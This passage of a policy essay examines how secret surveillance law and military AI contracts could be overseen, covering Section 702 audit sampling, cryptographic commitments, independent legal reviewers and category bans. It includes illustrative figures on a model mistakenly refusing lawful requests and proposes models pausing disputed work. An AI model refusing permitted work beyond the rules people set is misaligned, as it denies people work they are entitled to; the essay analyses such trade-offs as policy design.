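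An FBI lawyer approves each of the FBI's searches for Americans beforehand. Afterwards, the Justice Department's National Security Division and the FBI's own audit office review the search, and the division reports violations to the FISC and Congress. But all these reviewers work for the FBI or its parent department, and the published findings rest mostly on the division's view of the law. The inspector general did not judge individual searches and relied on the division's legal determinations.

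Some of the other reviewers are understaffed. The FBI's audit office has consistently had more than a dozen vacancies, and its head resigned in April 2025 after the bureau decided to eliminate the position. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programs, should have five members and needs three to conduct oversight business. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that the board had one member when its staff published a largely favorable report on Section 702 in April 2026, under a policy for operating without a quorum. The legal duty to audit every FBI search for an American was due to end by April 20, 2026.

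### What an auditor can tell without the opinion

Suppose an auditor has the complete log and the published statute but not the classified opinion. The auditor can establish that an analyst submitted purchased location records on a certain date, that the model matched several thousand phones to names, and that a supervisor approved the work under opinion number 17. If the approval had expired, or the records came from a different source than the analyst stated, the auditor can report a violation without seeing opinion 17.

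Many real violations are of this kind. In the year after April 2024, the National Security Division found that 127 of about 9,089 FBI searches for Americans, or 1.4 percent, broke the rules. About half met the legal standard but broke a procedural rule, such as the requirement for a lawyer's approval. Of the 68 that failed the standard, 37 contained typing errors and 13 left out a restriction, such as a limit to one type of case. An auditor could have caught most of these by comparing the log with the approval forms. Only 18 failed because the employee lacked enough facts to justify them, and judging those takes some knowledge of what the law requires.

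The auditor cannot tell whether the executive reading allows the matching, so an honest finding would say that the search violates the statute as published unless a withheld interpretation permits it. A vendor could still act on that finding, for example by asking whether an interpretation exists or, if its contract allows, pausing that kind of use. An auditor who had read opinion 17 could remove the condition, but would confirm only that the analyst had obeyed the government's lawyers. A body that rules on legality would have to decide whether the lawyers were right.

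Even an overseer with a security clearance may end up passing on the government's assurance. The Justice Department had promised to apply the 2024 definition of companies that must assist with Section 702 only to a secret category of provider. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) states that the government "has reported to PCLOB" that it kept the promise. The board's staff also wrote a classified version with more information, but a company that reads the public summary gets the government's assurance secondhand.

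### How many uses to check

The National Security Division could review every search for information about an American because there were only about 9,000 in a year. A language model that serves a whole military department could receive that many requests in a day, so auditors would have to review a sample.

If a fraction p of uses is improper, one random check misses the problem with probability 1 - p. All of n independent checks miss it with probability (1 - p)^n. The chance of finding at least one improper use is therefore:

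1 - (1 - p)^n

Say that one use in a thousand is improper, so p is 0.001. An auditor who checks 300 uses has only a 26 percent chance of finding one. To reach 95 percent, the auditor needs (0.999)^n to fall to 0.05, which takes about 3,000 checks. (For small values of p, the answer is always close to 3 divided by p.)

This assumes that the auditor recognizes every improper use. If the auditor recognizes only half of them, the effective rate drops to 0.0005 and the number of checks needed doubles to about 6,000. Secret law can make this much worse. An auditor who accepts a mistaken classified opinion will miss every improper use that the opinion wrongly permits, no matter how many uses are checked.

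Real audit samples can be too small to reliably catch rare abuses. In one FBI-wide review, the National Security Division took a random sample of 498 searches that employees had labeled as being about foreigners, and found four violations. A sample of that size is large enough to detect common mistakes, but it has only about a 39 percent chance of including at least one case of an abuse that occurs once in a thousand searches.

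A random sample with no improper uses can also leave many undetected. If an auditor checks 3,000 uses at random and finds nothing improper, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one use in a thousand is improper, but that could still mean nearly a thousand improper uses in a million. Some uses also matter more than others because they affect more people. The FBI once had a problem with "batch jobs", in which an employee ran many search terms at once and one bad setting could produce a large number of improper searches. Similarly, a single log entry for the phone-location request could cover a whole city. Auditors should probably read every entry that affects many people and sample the rest.

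The formula fails if the sample is not random. An agency that chooses which entries to show can hide whatever it likes, and sampling by office can mislead even when no one intends it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined the FBI's assessments, inquiries that agents can open without specific evidence of wrongdoing. GAO (2026) found that Justice Department auditors check a sample of national security assessments at each field office about every four years. If one office were responsible for all the abuse, the auditors would have about a one-in-four chance of visiting it in a given year, however many files they read at other offices. Between visits, the bureau relies on employees to report their own violations, and it acknowledges that this probably produces an undercount.

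Missing records cause a similar problem. An inspector general selected 29 FBI surveillance applications for review, and the bureau could not find the supporting documentation for four of them, according to Axios' *DOJ watchdog finds flaws in FISA process beyond Carter Page application* (2020). An auditor who leaves out such files may miss the worst ones.

### Searches that nobody counted

Sampling a log cannot find a use that was never recorded. Suppose analysts make a million requests, 1,000 of them improper, and 900 of the improper ones go through a tool that keeps no records. The log contains the other 100, about one in every 10,000 entries. An auditor would need to check about 30,000 entries for a 95 percent chance of finding even one of those, and could not find the 900 by checking every entry.

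In August 2024, Justice Department overseers learned that the FBI was using a "filtering" tool on Section 702 data. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, describes it as a dropdown menu that let agents narrow their searches. According to the Brennan Center for Justice, employees used the tool to search for Americans, and the FBI did not count or audit those searches, record reasons for them, or get the required approvals. The department told the FISC that it had shut the tool down in early 2025. The Brennan Center thinks the true number of searches for 2024 is probably unknowable.

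The published compliance rates still look excellent. The inspector general's figures work out to 98.6 percent for the first year under the 2024 law. PCLOB reported 98.5 percent for part of that year, and also reported that searches for Americans fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025. ODNI's *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* puts compliance at 98.9 percent, but specifies that this covers searches that the FBI identified as concerning Americans and the National Security Division reviewed. The division also checked searches that employees had labeled as searches for foreigners, and found that 0.6 percent were actually for Americans. One person relying on outdated guidance made more than half of these errors.

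PCLOB's staff published their report on April 2, 2026. A week later, as The American Prospect (2026) recounts, *The New York Times* revealed that the FISC, in its secret March opinion, had objected to the agencies' filtering tools. The FBI was reportedly using a second tool much like the first, this time apparently with the Justice Department's approval, and the NSA and CIA had similar tools. Wyden told his colleagues that the opinion describes "serious abuses". He could be right even if the official rates are accurate for the searches they cover.

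The underlying disagreement seems to be over whether narrowing a set of results to particular people counts as a new search. If government lawyers decide that it does not, employees need not log it, and an audit of the log will find no violations. A legal interpretation, possibly a secret one, can therefore affect both what the auditor sees and how the auditor judges it. For this reason, the rule for logging a model's use should be technical. The software should record every input, answer and tool use, whether or not a lawyer would call it a search. An AI agent may run dozens of searches to answer one question, and the log should contain all of them.

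### What the AI contracts provide

No published military AI contract gives the vendor or a third party a right to audit the government's use. The wording OpenAI released requires uses to be consistent with "well-established safety and oversight protocols" but does not identify them. OpenAI relies on its own classifiers and cleared staff instead. In March, it said the Pentagon planned a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and officials to discuss new capabilities, privacy and national security, but it did not say that the group would see any records of use.

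The blacked-out "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February amendment could contain an audit right, and the classified contracts of other vendors might too. But a vendor could learn little from an audit without a log that it had some reason to trust.

A workable contract term would let an auditor with a security clearance, acceptable to both sides, draw a random sample from the complete log of uses and check it against the approvals and any legal opinions the government agreed to show. The auditor would give the vendor the number and type of violations but no operational details. For example, the vendor might learn that 12 of 6,000 sampled uses lacked a valid approval and that 40 depended on a legal interpretation the auditor could not read. It could then ask about the 40 without knowing whom the analysts were looking for.

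The Pentagon could object that audits discourage lawful work, and the FBI's experience partly supports this. Witnesses told the inspector general about "audit fatigue", and some employees called the penalties for improper searches "FISA jail". PCLOB warned that employees who avoid legitimate searches could miss threats. The fear seems out of proportion to the penalties. The FBI found negligence in six of the more than 800 cases it decided under its accountability rules by November 2024. One field office requires written reasons and a lawyer's approval for every search of Section 702 data, even searches for foreigners, and employees there said they appreciated the "top cover". Automatic logging would also add little work for analysts, who would have to write reasons only for sensitive requests.

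### Proving facts about a secret text

Cryptographers have proposed a way for outsiders to check some things without reading either the log or the opinion. Goldwasser and Park (2017), in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, designed a system for auditing secret records against secret rules. Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, built and tested a related system for court-ordered surveillance. Applied to the phone-location case, the method would go roughly like this:

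1. When OLC finishes its opinion, the agency adds a long random string to the text and runs both through a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length. The agency publishes the result, called a commitment, on a ledger that anyone can read and nobody can edit. Outsiders cannot work back to the text, and the random string stops them from testing guesses.
2. When the analyst uses the model, the agency publishes a commitment to the log entry in the same way.
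3. The agency publishes a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of data that convinces a reader that a statement about the hidden texts is true without revealing anything else about them. The statement might be that the approval in the log entry is one of those the agency committed to that month.
4. If the government later declassifies the opinion, it releases the text and the random string. Anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that this is the text from step 1. If the agency had changed even a comma, the result would not match.

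To make the proof in step 3, the agency has to express the statement as a calculation that gives "yes" only when the hidden texts match the published commitments and satisfy the rule. It is practically impossible to construct a valid proof without hidden texts that give "yes". One of the proofs that Frankle and colleagues tested concerns two commitments, c1 and c2. The agency shows that it knows texts m1 and m2 and random strings r1 and r2 for which:

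c1 = H(m1, r1), c2 = H(m2, r2), and m1 = m2

Here H is the hash function. In the example, m1 is the email address in a judge's order and m2 is the address in the agency's demand to a company. The public learns that the agency asked for the account the judge approved, but not whose account it was. Another version shows that the address matches one of up to 1,000 orders without revealing which. Each proof took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to create and well under a second to check.

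Goldwasser and Park's system hides both the rule and the record. It also prevents an agency from backdating an entry, and one variant can charge a fee for a violation without revealing the record.

If the NSA had used such a system for its phone-records program, it could have committed to the FISC's order in 2006 and proved, for each search, that the number was on an approved list. The public would have known that a secret order existed and that analysts were keeping to the list, but not how the government interpreted "relevant". The proofs would have remained valid after the Second Circuit rejected that interpretation, because they show only that the records are consistent with the rule.

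The rule also has to be one a computer can apply. A computer can easily check that an approval is less than 180 days old. Deciding whether "specific facts make this search reasonably likely to return foreign intelligence" requires a person's judgment, and the proof could show only that an official had signed a statement saying so. That statement is another certification, though with better evidence of when the official signed it and what it covered.

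The setup also requires some trust, because anyone who knew the random numbers used to create the system's keys could forge proofs. Frankle and colleagues suggest having several institutions, such as the Supreme Court and the office that administers the federal courts, generate the keys together, so that forgery would be impossible if even one of them were honest.

Later work has mostly moved toward ordinary legal disputes. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2023) considers cases where people must reveal private or proprietary information to prove something about it. *Using Zero-Knowledge to Reconcile Law Enforcement Secrecy and Fair Trial Rights* applies the technique to secret police software, drawing on real prosecutions. An article in *Communications of the ACM* describes an "Enforcer" that checks surveillance against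 the terms of a court order without learning who the targets are. These projects start from a definite order or program, which is easier to check than a legal opinion full of judgment calls.

A harder problem is that an agency can commit to a false log entry, or to none. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone cannot ensure that a ledger matches real events. Their design relies partly on the agency and the company watching each other. If the agency commits to one demand and sends another, the company can tell the judge. The system cannot detect collusion between the two, and they leave it to judges to check the ledger when the data appears as evidence in court. Intelligence analysis seldom reaches court, and a vendor that has handed over a model like Claude Gov never sees the agency's request.

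A vendor that runs its model in the cloud could do more. Its servers could automatically make a cryptographic commitment to every request and answer, without any employee reading the contents, and send the commitments to an inspector general. This would need only the hashing in the first two steps, which takes little computation, and none of the elaborate proofs. An auditor with access to the agency's log could then compare it with the commitments and find any entry that the agency had altered or left out.

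## Independent legal review

An auditor can report that forty uses of a model depended on a legal opinion nobody outside the government has read, but someone still has to decide whether the opinion is right. Independent legal review gives that decision to a person outside the operating agency who reads both the secret law and the facts. The vendor then relies on that person's judgment.

As with a certification, the vendor takes the reviewer's answer on trust. But a reviewer who is free to disagree with the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) will sometimes refuse approval, so that reviewer's approval is stronger evidence that a use is lawful than approval from an official who has to follow OLC.

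How free a reviewer is to disagree, and how much the disagreement matters, depends on:

- who appoints the reviewer and who can remove them, since people are slow to contradict someone who can fire them
- whether anyone argues the other side, because a reviewer who hears only the agency has to think of every objection alone
- whether the review comes before the use, while the analyst still doesn't have the names
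- whether the ruling binds the agency or only advises it

The table applies these tests to the American bodies that review secret programs, the military lawyers who review new weapons, and the British judges who approve surveillance warrants.

| Reviewer | Who appoints and removes them? | Does anyone argue the other side? | Does review come before the use? | Does the ruling bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
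| FISC judges | The chief justice picks federal judges, who have life tenure, for terms of up to seven years | Sometimes: an outside advocate, or a company that objects | Yes, except in emergencies | Yes |
| Inspectors general of the large agencies | The president appoints them with Senate approval and can remove them | No | Rarely | No |
| Congressional intelligence committees | Party leaders in each chamber | Members may, but nobody has that job | Sometimes | No, unless Congress passes a law |
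| PCLOB | The president appoints members with Senate approval; his power to remove them is in dispute | Members may dissent | Sometimes, as advice | No |
| US military lawyers who review weapons | The armed services and the Pentagon | No | Yes | Yes, under Pentagon policy |
| British judicial commissioners | The prime minister appoints senior judges for three years; removal normally takes a vote of both Houses of Parliament | No | Yes, except in urgent cases | Yes, though a minister can ask the chief commissioner to reconsider |

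### What the surveillance court changes

The FISC does best on these tests, but critics say it approves too much. The Record reports that some policymakers, particularly House Republicans, call it a "rubber stamp". James Boasberg, a former presiding judge of the court, disagrees. According to Law360's *US judge says FISA court not rubber stamp for US intelligence agencies*, he said the judges require changes to about 20 percent of applications before approving them.

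The court's figures can be used to argue that its review is lax or that it is strict. The Department of Justice (2026) told Congress that in 2025 the court approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance and changed eight of them. But the government has to submit a draft at least seven days before it wants a hearing, and much of the negotiation happens over that draft. The court received 257 drafts for surveillance and physical searches combined. It granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and refused three outright, so 39 percent were not granted as proposed. The comparable share for 2024 was about 26 percent, according to figures from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts.

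The office's count of modifications includes minor ones, such as a new reporting requirement or a shorter time limit, as well as changes to the description of the target. Boasberg's examples of what judges ask are also mostly about facts, such as how agents know that the target, and not his wife, will use a certain computer. The figures are therefore fairly good evidence that judges check individual applications carefully, but weak evidence about how often they reject the government's reading of a statute. The Section 215 rulings went wrong in how they read the statute.

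Under Section 702, judges review the government's surveillance rules about once a year. Those rules apply to everyone the agencies target, but judges do not approve the individual targets. ODNI put the number of targets at 349,823 for 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

This yearly review sometimes changes a program. In 2024 Congress let the government use Section 702 against international drug trafficking. The government proposed rules for the new collection, and in February 2025 the court rejected part of them. FISA requires information about Americans to be necessary to a foreign intelligence purpose, not merely related to it, and the NSA and CIA had left that stricter standard out of their rules for keeping and searching the data. As ODNI describes it, the agencies amended the rules and the court approved them in April. The correction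 was narrow, but the judges had disagreed with the government about the law in secret, and the government accepted the change before the program started.

In its March 2026 ruling on filtering tools, the court approved another year of surveillance but gave the government until April 16 to appeal or fix the problems it had found, according to *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026). On April 16, Wyden told the Senate that the government used to work with the court to fix such problems, but that the press was now reporting an appeal (Congressional Record, 2026). No outcome has been made public.

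A court can also rule only on what reaches it. Between 2018 and 2024, Section 702 required the FBI to get a court order before looking at Americans' data in certain criminal investigations. Goitein (2026) told Congress in January that the bureau never complied. More than 25 civil society groups now want Congress to require a court order before any search for Americans' private communications. As of mid-November, Congress had not decided whether to renew Section 702 in the annual defense bill. The phone-location request would not reach the FISC either, because the government interprets the law as not requiring a court order for a purchase.

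A favorable ruling does not always reassure the companies that must act on it. In 2024, two service providers privately warned that they would stop complying if Section 702 expired, even though the FISC had already renewed the program's rules for that year.

### The outside advocates

Goitein argued in 2016 that judges who hear only from the government are less likely to get the law right. Congress had tried to address this in 2015 by requiring the FISC to appoint an outside advocate, formally called an amicus curiae, when an application raises a novel or significant question of law, unless the court finds the appointment inappropriate. In 2024 Congress extended the requirement to the yearly review of Section 702, where the court can also decline if an appointment would cause undue delay.

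The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae* lists six lawyers and four technical experts. One of the lawyers, Marc Zwillinger, represented Yahoo in 2008 without being allowed to see the government's classified filings. As an amicus, he can read such material if the court considers it relevant.

The surveillance courts appointed five people as advocates in 2024, for a total of seven appointments, and never invoked the exceptions. That is a small number compared with 352 applications, but most applications probably raise no new legal question. According to ODNI, the FISC appointed advocates again in 2025 to examine how the legal interpretations behind the drug-trafficking program would affect the rest of Section 702.

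The advocates advise the court and have no client. They cannot appeal on their own, and the judge decides whether a question is new enough to need them. A government lawyer who presents a new reading as a routine application of an old one might therefore avoid opposition. Still, an advocate would have been an easy improvement in 2006, when nobody before the court was responsible for asking what "relevant" excluded.

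### Inspectors general, committees and the oversight board

Inspectors general can read a great deal of classified material, and their 2009 report is one of the best accounts of Stellar Wind. But it came almost eight years after the program began, and an inspector general can only recommend changes. The defense secretary can forbid the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate intelligence matters or sensitive operational plans, as long as he notifies Congress. The president can remove an inspector general after giving Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons. In January 2025 President Trump fired about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's, without that notice. A federal judge later found the firings unlawful but declined to reinstate the officials who had sued.

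Members of the intelligence committees do not depend on the president for their jobs. The agencies have to keep the committees "fully and currently informed", and the committees can hold closed hearings, issue subpoenas and write bills that cut off money. But they do not rule on particular uses, and no committee can end a program alone. Senate rules let the Senate committee vote to publish classified information, and if the president objects, the full Senate decides. In practice, Wyden told his colleagues, the committee's leaders asked for the March 2026 opinion and the administration refused. Goitein also thinks legislators have less reason to work hard at oversight when their voters cannot watch.

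The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) was supposed to combine access with independence. Midpage's case summary, *Travis LeBlanc v. United States* (2025), describes a bipartisan board of five members who are confirmed by the Senate for staggered six-year terms and may not be executive branch employees. In January 2025 Trump fired its three Democrats. Judge Reggie Walton held that two of the firings were illegal (Nextgov/FCW, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025), but the case went to an appeals court. James was still urging protection for the board in mid-November 2026 (*Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, 2026).

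That month Beth Williams, a Republican, was the only member named on PCLOB's *Events and Press* page. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Fires Democrats from Privacy Oversight Board* reports that without a quorum the board cannot open new investigations, although its staff can continue existing ones. The staff have still criticized an agency, finding in one recent report that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigor and clarity. Williams, however, has published an op-ed urging Congress to renew Section 702, the program her staff assessed in April. She may well be right, but on a full board another member could have published a dissent.

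The litigation also points to a difficulty in designing a stronger reviewer. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the appeals court in Washington upheld the firing of officials at two other agencies because of the executive power they exercised. PCLOB's members can argue that they only give advice. If that distinction holds, a reviewer inside the executive branch would become easier to fire as its rulings became more binding, while a judge would not.

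### Weapons lawyers and British judges

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires countries that develop or acquire new weapons or new "means or methods of warfare" to determine whether international law would forbid their use in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews of new weapons under its own policy since 1974. Its Directive 3000.09 requires reviews of autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding.

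These reviews come early enough to change a design, which is a real advantage. They suit a missile better than a language model, however. A lawyer can often tell from a missile's design and test results whether it is capable of hitting a military target without hitting everything around it. The legality of a model depends much more on what somebody asks it to do, and a general-purpose model that sorts boats by suspected cargo may not count as a weapon under the American policy at all. (The words "means or methods of warfare" in Article 36 might reach it.)

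The American reviewers also work for the services that want the weapons, and they are bound by OLC's interpretations. In February 2025 Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks. Their successors may be good lawyers, but they know why their predecessors were removed.

Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister who signs a surveillance warrant must normally get a judicial commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge, to approve it before it takes effect. The commissioner reads the classified case and decides whether the minister could properly conclude that the surveillance was necessary and proportionate. In an urgent case, the warrant takes effect at once and the commissioner has three working days to rule. If the commissioner refuses to approve it, the agency has to stop the surveillance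 and may have to destroy what it collected.

The act also requires a warrant for an intelligence agency to keep or examine a "bulk personal dataset", which is information about many people, most of them of no interest to the agency. Purchased phone-location records for a whole city would probably qualify. So in the phone-location case, a British agency would need a judge's approval, while an American one relies on its own lawyers. The judge would approve the dataset as a whole, not each search, and would hear no opposing argument. The judge would also apply the standards of ordinary judicial review, which leave the minister some room for judgment. Even so, a British vendor could ask whether a warrant existed and, if it did, would know that someone outside the agency had reviewed the case for it.

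### Secret AI inside secret agencies

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former White House national security lawyer, expects AI to make the work of all such reviewers harder. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, she explains the argument of her 2025 book. Outsiders cannot see how national security agencies make decisions, and often nobody, including the users, can see how an AI system reached its answer. When agencies use AI in secret, a reviewer has to overcome both obstacles.

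In the phone-location case, a reviewer might read the classified opinion and the whole log and still not notice that the model made a mistake. For example, the model might match a phone to the wrong apartment in a large building. The log would show a name but not the reason for the match, and the legal argument for the search may have depended on the matches being reliable. The reviewer would also need error rates and test results. In *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, a review of the book, Patel (2025) notes Deeks's point that even government lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind an algorithm that a contractor trained.

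Since the public cannot watch national security agencies use AI, Deeks wants others to act as its surrogates. The familiar ones are Congress, courts, executive branch lawyers, inspectors general and whistleblowers. She proposes that Congress regulate high-risk national security AI with a statute modeled on the one for covert action, and that the executive branch set up an interagency review of risky tools. She also suggests an expert board that might resemble the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Her less familiar surrogates are foreign allies, state and local governments, and technology companies, which can bargain with the agencies because they have information or infrastructure the agencies need.

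Patel supports much of this but has two doubts. First, reporting rules for covert action are designed for separate operations that someone can identify and report, whereas a military AI system may run continuously in the background. Congress would have to say which decisions trigger a report. Second, she doubts that technology companies would restrain the agencies they sell to, since those companies have pushed for more military AI and may misdescribe their own systems.

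The events of 2026 partly support both of them. Anthropic did use its bargaining power, over exactly the kind of use Deeks worries about, but the government expelled it and eight other companies agreed to lawful operational use. A vendor seems better suited to raising a legal question than to deciding it.

### A referral path for AI contracts

A lawful-use contract could give the vendor that smaller role. Before signing, the two sides would choose a few reviewers, perhaps retired federal judges, with clearances and fixed terms. Neither side could dismiss one alone. A disputed use would then go through these steps:

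1. The vendor, the model or any government employee refers the use to a reviewer, stating what the model would do and which published law seems to forbid it. After the FBI's six years of ignoring a court-order rule, the agency should not be the only party able to refer.
2. The model pauses that kind of work and carries on with everything else.
3. The agency gives the reviewer the facts and every legal interpretation it relies on. The reviewer then has seven days to rule, the same notice the FISC gets. The clock starts only once the agency has handed everything over, so it gains nothing by stalling. If the reviewer is late, the work resumes until the ruling arrives.
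4. A second cleared lawyer argues against the use.
5. The reviewer decides whether the use is lawful on the court reading.
6. The vendor learns only whether the answer is yes, no, or yes with conditions. The agency's software attaches a yes to later requests of the same kind until the approval expires.

In the phone-location case, the advocate would rely on *Carpenter*, and the agency's lawyers would rely on their classified opinion. The reviewer might allow the analyst to match phones seen near a foreign courier's known addresses, but not every phone in the city. The vendor could build a device limit into the approval without knowing anything about the courier.

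The ruling would settle only what the vendor has to supply. OLC could still consider the wider search lawful, and the agency could run it with other tools. The proposal is therefore more modest than a court order, and probably easier to reconcile with the president's authority over the executive branch. Federal law already lets agencies accept binding arbitration of some disputes. But the government would have to show OLC opinions to someone it could not fire, and it has guarded those opinions even from its own staff. It could also remove a reviewer by revoking their clearance, so the contract should suspend a disputed use until a replacement arrives.

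The vendor of a model like Claude Gov sees no requests, so the model itself would have to make any referral for independent legal review, and somebody would have to build a channel for that.

### Whether it would slow the military down

Emil Michael objected to having to call Anthropic for an exception in the middle of an operation, and he could make a similar complaint about a reviewer who has seven days to decide. An urgency rule would address most of that complaint. If a named senior official declared in writing that waiting would endanger lives or lose the target, the model would continue immediately. The reviewer would rule within three working days, as in Britain. If the reviewer refused approval, the agency would stop and delete the results. American agencies already work under a similar rule in FISA, which lets the attorney general approve emergency surveillance and then apply to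 the FISC within seven days.

Deleting the results cannot undo a death in an airstrike, so for lethal uses the reviewer would have to examine the targeting criteria in advance. Military planning often leaves time for that. The first boat strikes, for example, came four weeks after Hegseth ordered them, and a reviewer could have read the draft criteria and heard the arguments in one week. A unit under fire does not have that time, and referral would then provide little more than a ruling for future cases.

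Officials could also call everything urgent. The contract could require them to report to the intelligence committees how often they declare something urgent. This would make a sudden rise easy to notice, though it would not prevent abuse.

The number of referrals may be a bigger problem than the time each one takes. In the earlier illustrative example, the model was unsure about roughly 1,500 of 10,000 requests. At an hour each, reviewing them would take one person most of a working year, and a large department could generate that many in a day. The reviewer would therefore have to rule on kinds of use rather than individual requests. If the 1,500 requests raised twenty legal questions between them, the reviewer would need to make only twenty rulings.

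### Whether the reviewer would come to agree with the agency

Reviewers who spend years reading an agency's secrets may start to think like the agency. They depend on it for facts, and they will hear far more about attacks that surveillance might prevent than about people it might harm. This can happen without corruption. The FISC's judges had life tenure and still renewed the phone-records orders for seven years.

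With the same illustrative numbers, if the reviewer always follows the agency's legal opinion, the model still helps with 450 of the 500 unlawful requests and refuses 95 lawful ones. If the reviewer instead judges 80 percent of referred requests correctly, whatever the agency thinks, the model helps with 136 unlawful requests, made up of 45 that never raised a doubt and 91 that the reviewer wrongly approved. It also refuses about 207 lawful ones. The reviewer's willingness to disagree accounts for all of this large gain in protection, which comes with a moderate number of mistakes.

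The contract can encourage that willingness by limiting reviewers to a single term, so that nobody hopes for reappointment, and by having a second reviewer redo a random sample of cases without knowing the first result. The opposing lawyer matters more than either measure, because that lawyer's job is to contest the agency's argument.

The vendor should also receive a yearly count of approvals and refusals. In the example, about three in ten referred requests are unlawful, so a panel that approved thirty different requests in a row would almost certainly have approved some unlawful ones. A real vendor would not know the true share, but a long run of approvals would still be a good reason to ask for new reviewers.

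## Banning categories of use whatever the law says

A category ban forbids a described kind of use whether or not the law permits it, so the vendor or the model only has to know what the analyst is doing to apply the ban. A contract needs a reviewer with access to classified opinions only if its terms depend on whether a use is lawful.

Suppose the contract in the phone-location case banned using the model to link the location records of more than a hundred people in the United States to their names. The model would then refuse to do the matching even if the government lawyers were right, in their classified opinion, that the statute allows it. The request contains nearly everything the model needs to make that decision: thousands of devices, coordinates in an American city and an instruction to find names.

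A categorical ban works only if a reader can apply it without doing legal research. OpenAI's published limit on autonomous weapons fails that test because it applies only where law or policy requires human control. A surveillance ban that used FISA's definition of "surveillance" would also fail, since the government could reinterpret the definition in secret. "People in the United States" is safer wording than "U.S. persons", which has its own legal definition.

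A ban does not help with the other two conditions, that somebody knows the facts and that somebody can stop the use. An analyst could still hide the match by doing the last step outside the model. Anthropic's bans were clear enough for the Pentagon to object to them, but with Claude Gov the company could neither know the facts nor stop the use.

A model can also misjudge whether a request falls within a ban. Suppose, again for illustration, that 100 of an agency's 10,000 requests are banned and the model refuses 95 of them. If it also refuses 1 percent of the other 9,900, it makes 99 mistaken refusals, slightly more than its 95 correct ones. These mistakes would still be easier to fix than mistakes about secret law, because the vendor and the agency could both read the request and the ban.

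### Anthropic's two bans

Amodei gave the Pentagon different reasons for banning lethal autonomous warfare than for banning mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. He thought that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could be grave. His main concern about surveillance was that AI makes things possible that existing law did not anticipate. In a January 15 email, he wrote that his proposals came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and did not second-guess the Pentagon's expertise in running operations.

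The argument from reliability could stop applying, because a later version of Claude might pass every relevant test. The Pentagon already tests each new version itself, so it can collect its own evidence. The argument about surveillance gets stronger as models improve, because a better model can keep track of more people.

Both bans have unclear boundaries. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, says that full autonomy would involve Claude identifying a military target, determining that the criteria for attacking it were satisfied, and launching the strike. Hard cases arise when a person does one of these steps, or when a search covers many people to find a few.

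| Use | Is it lawful under published law? | Is it within Anthropic's bans? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching every phone in an American city to a name, using purchased records | Unsettled | Yes, on an ordinary reading of "mass surveillance" |
| Tracing a foreign courier's contacts in purchased records, which turns up forty Americans | Unsettled | Unclear: forty people are hardly a mass, but the search went through everyone's records |
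| Reading one American's emails without a warrant or any exception to the need for one | No | No: it affects one person |
| Ranking bombing targets, with an officer approving each strike | Yes, if the targets are legitimate | Probably not, unless the approval is a formality |
| Running a ship's defenses against incoming missiles without human approval | Generally yes | Unclear: it is autonomous warfare, but may not be lethal |
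| Sorting boats for strikes that an officer then orders | Disputed | No: a person makes the decision |

The officer's approval is the hardest of these to define. If a model proposes 300 targets in an hour and one officer approves them all, the officer spends an average of 12 seconds on each. A ban that requires only "a human decision" would allow this. A stricter ban could require the officer to see the evidence for each target and to have enough time to reject the target. Anthropic's ban reportedly did not stop the military from using the company's models to help identify targets in Iran.

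An unclear boundary around a prohibited use can cause trouble in practice. According to the D.C. Circuit, a dispute over whether Anthropic's prohibitions barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that quotes the ruling at length, identifies the operation as the January 3 one to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the dispute, which began with an executive's question, was a misunderstanding.

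The Pentagon became worried even though capturing one foreign leader is not mass surveillance of Americans and nothing public suggests that Claude killed anyone autonomously. A vendor could make such worry less likely by agreeing on examples of what its bans cover before signing, so that a commander would not have to guess what a question from the vendor meant.

The table also shows that two bans can't replace a lawful-use clause. Reading one person's emails without a warrant is a serious violation, but it falls outside both bans. The boat strikes also fall outside them as long as an officer orders each one, even if the ACLU is right that the killings are murder. A vendor that wanted to stay out of those cases would need either more bans or a way to judge legality.

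### Purchased data

A ban matters most when a use may be lawful but the vendor still does not want to support it. Purchased data about Americans is the clearest example. A vendor that objected to the phone-location request under a lawful-use clause would have to argue that a court would extend *Carpenter* to purchases. If the contract banned the use of purchased records, the vendor would only have to point to the table of coordinates.

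This is also the best illustration of Amodei's claim about outdated law. Suppose an analyst needs ten minutes to work out from a phone's movements where its owner lives. 10,000 phones would take about 1,670 hours, or most of a working year, so an agency would do this only for people it had a reason to investigate. A model might finish all of them in an afternoon. Labor costs made it impractical to identify a whole city from purchased records, so Congress never had to decide whether agencies could.

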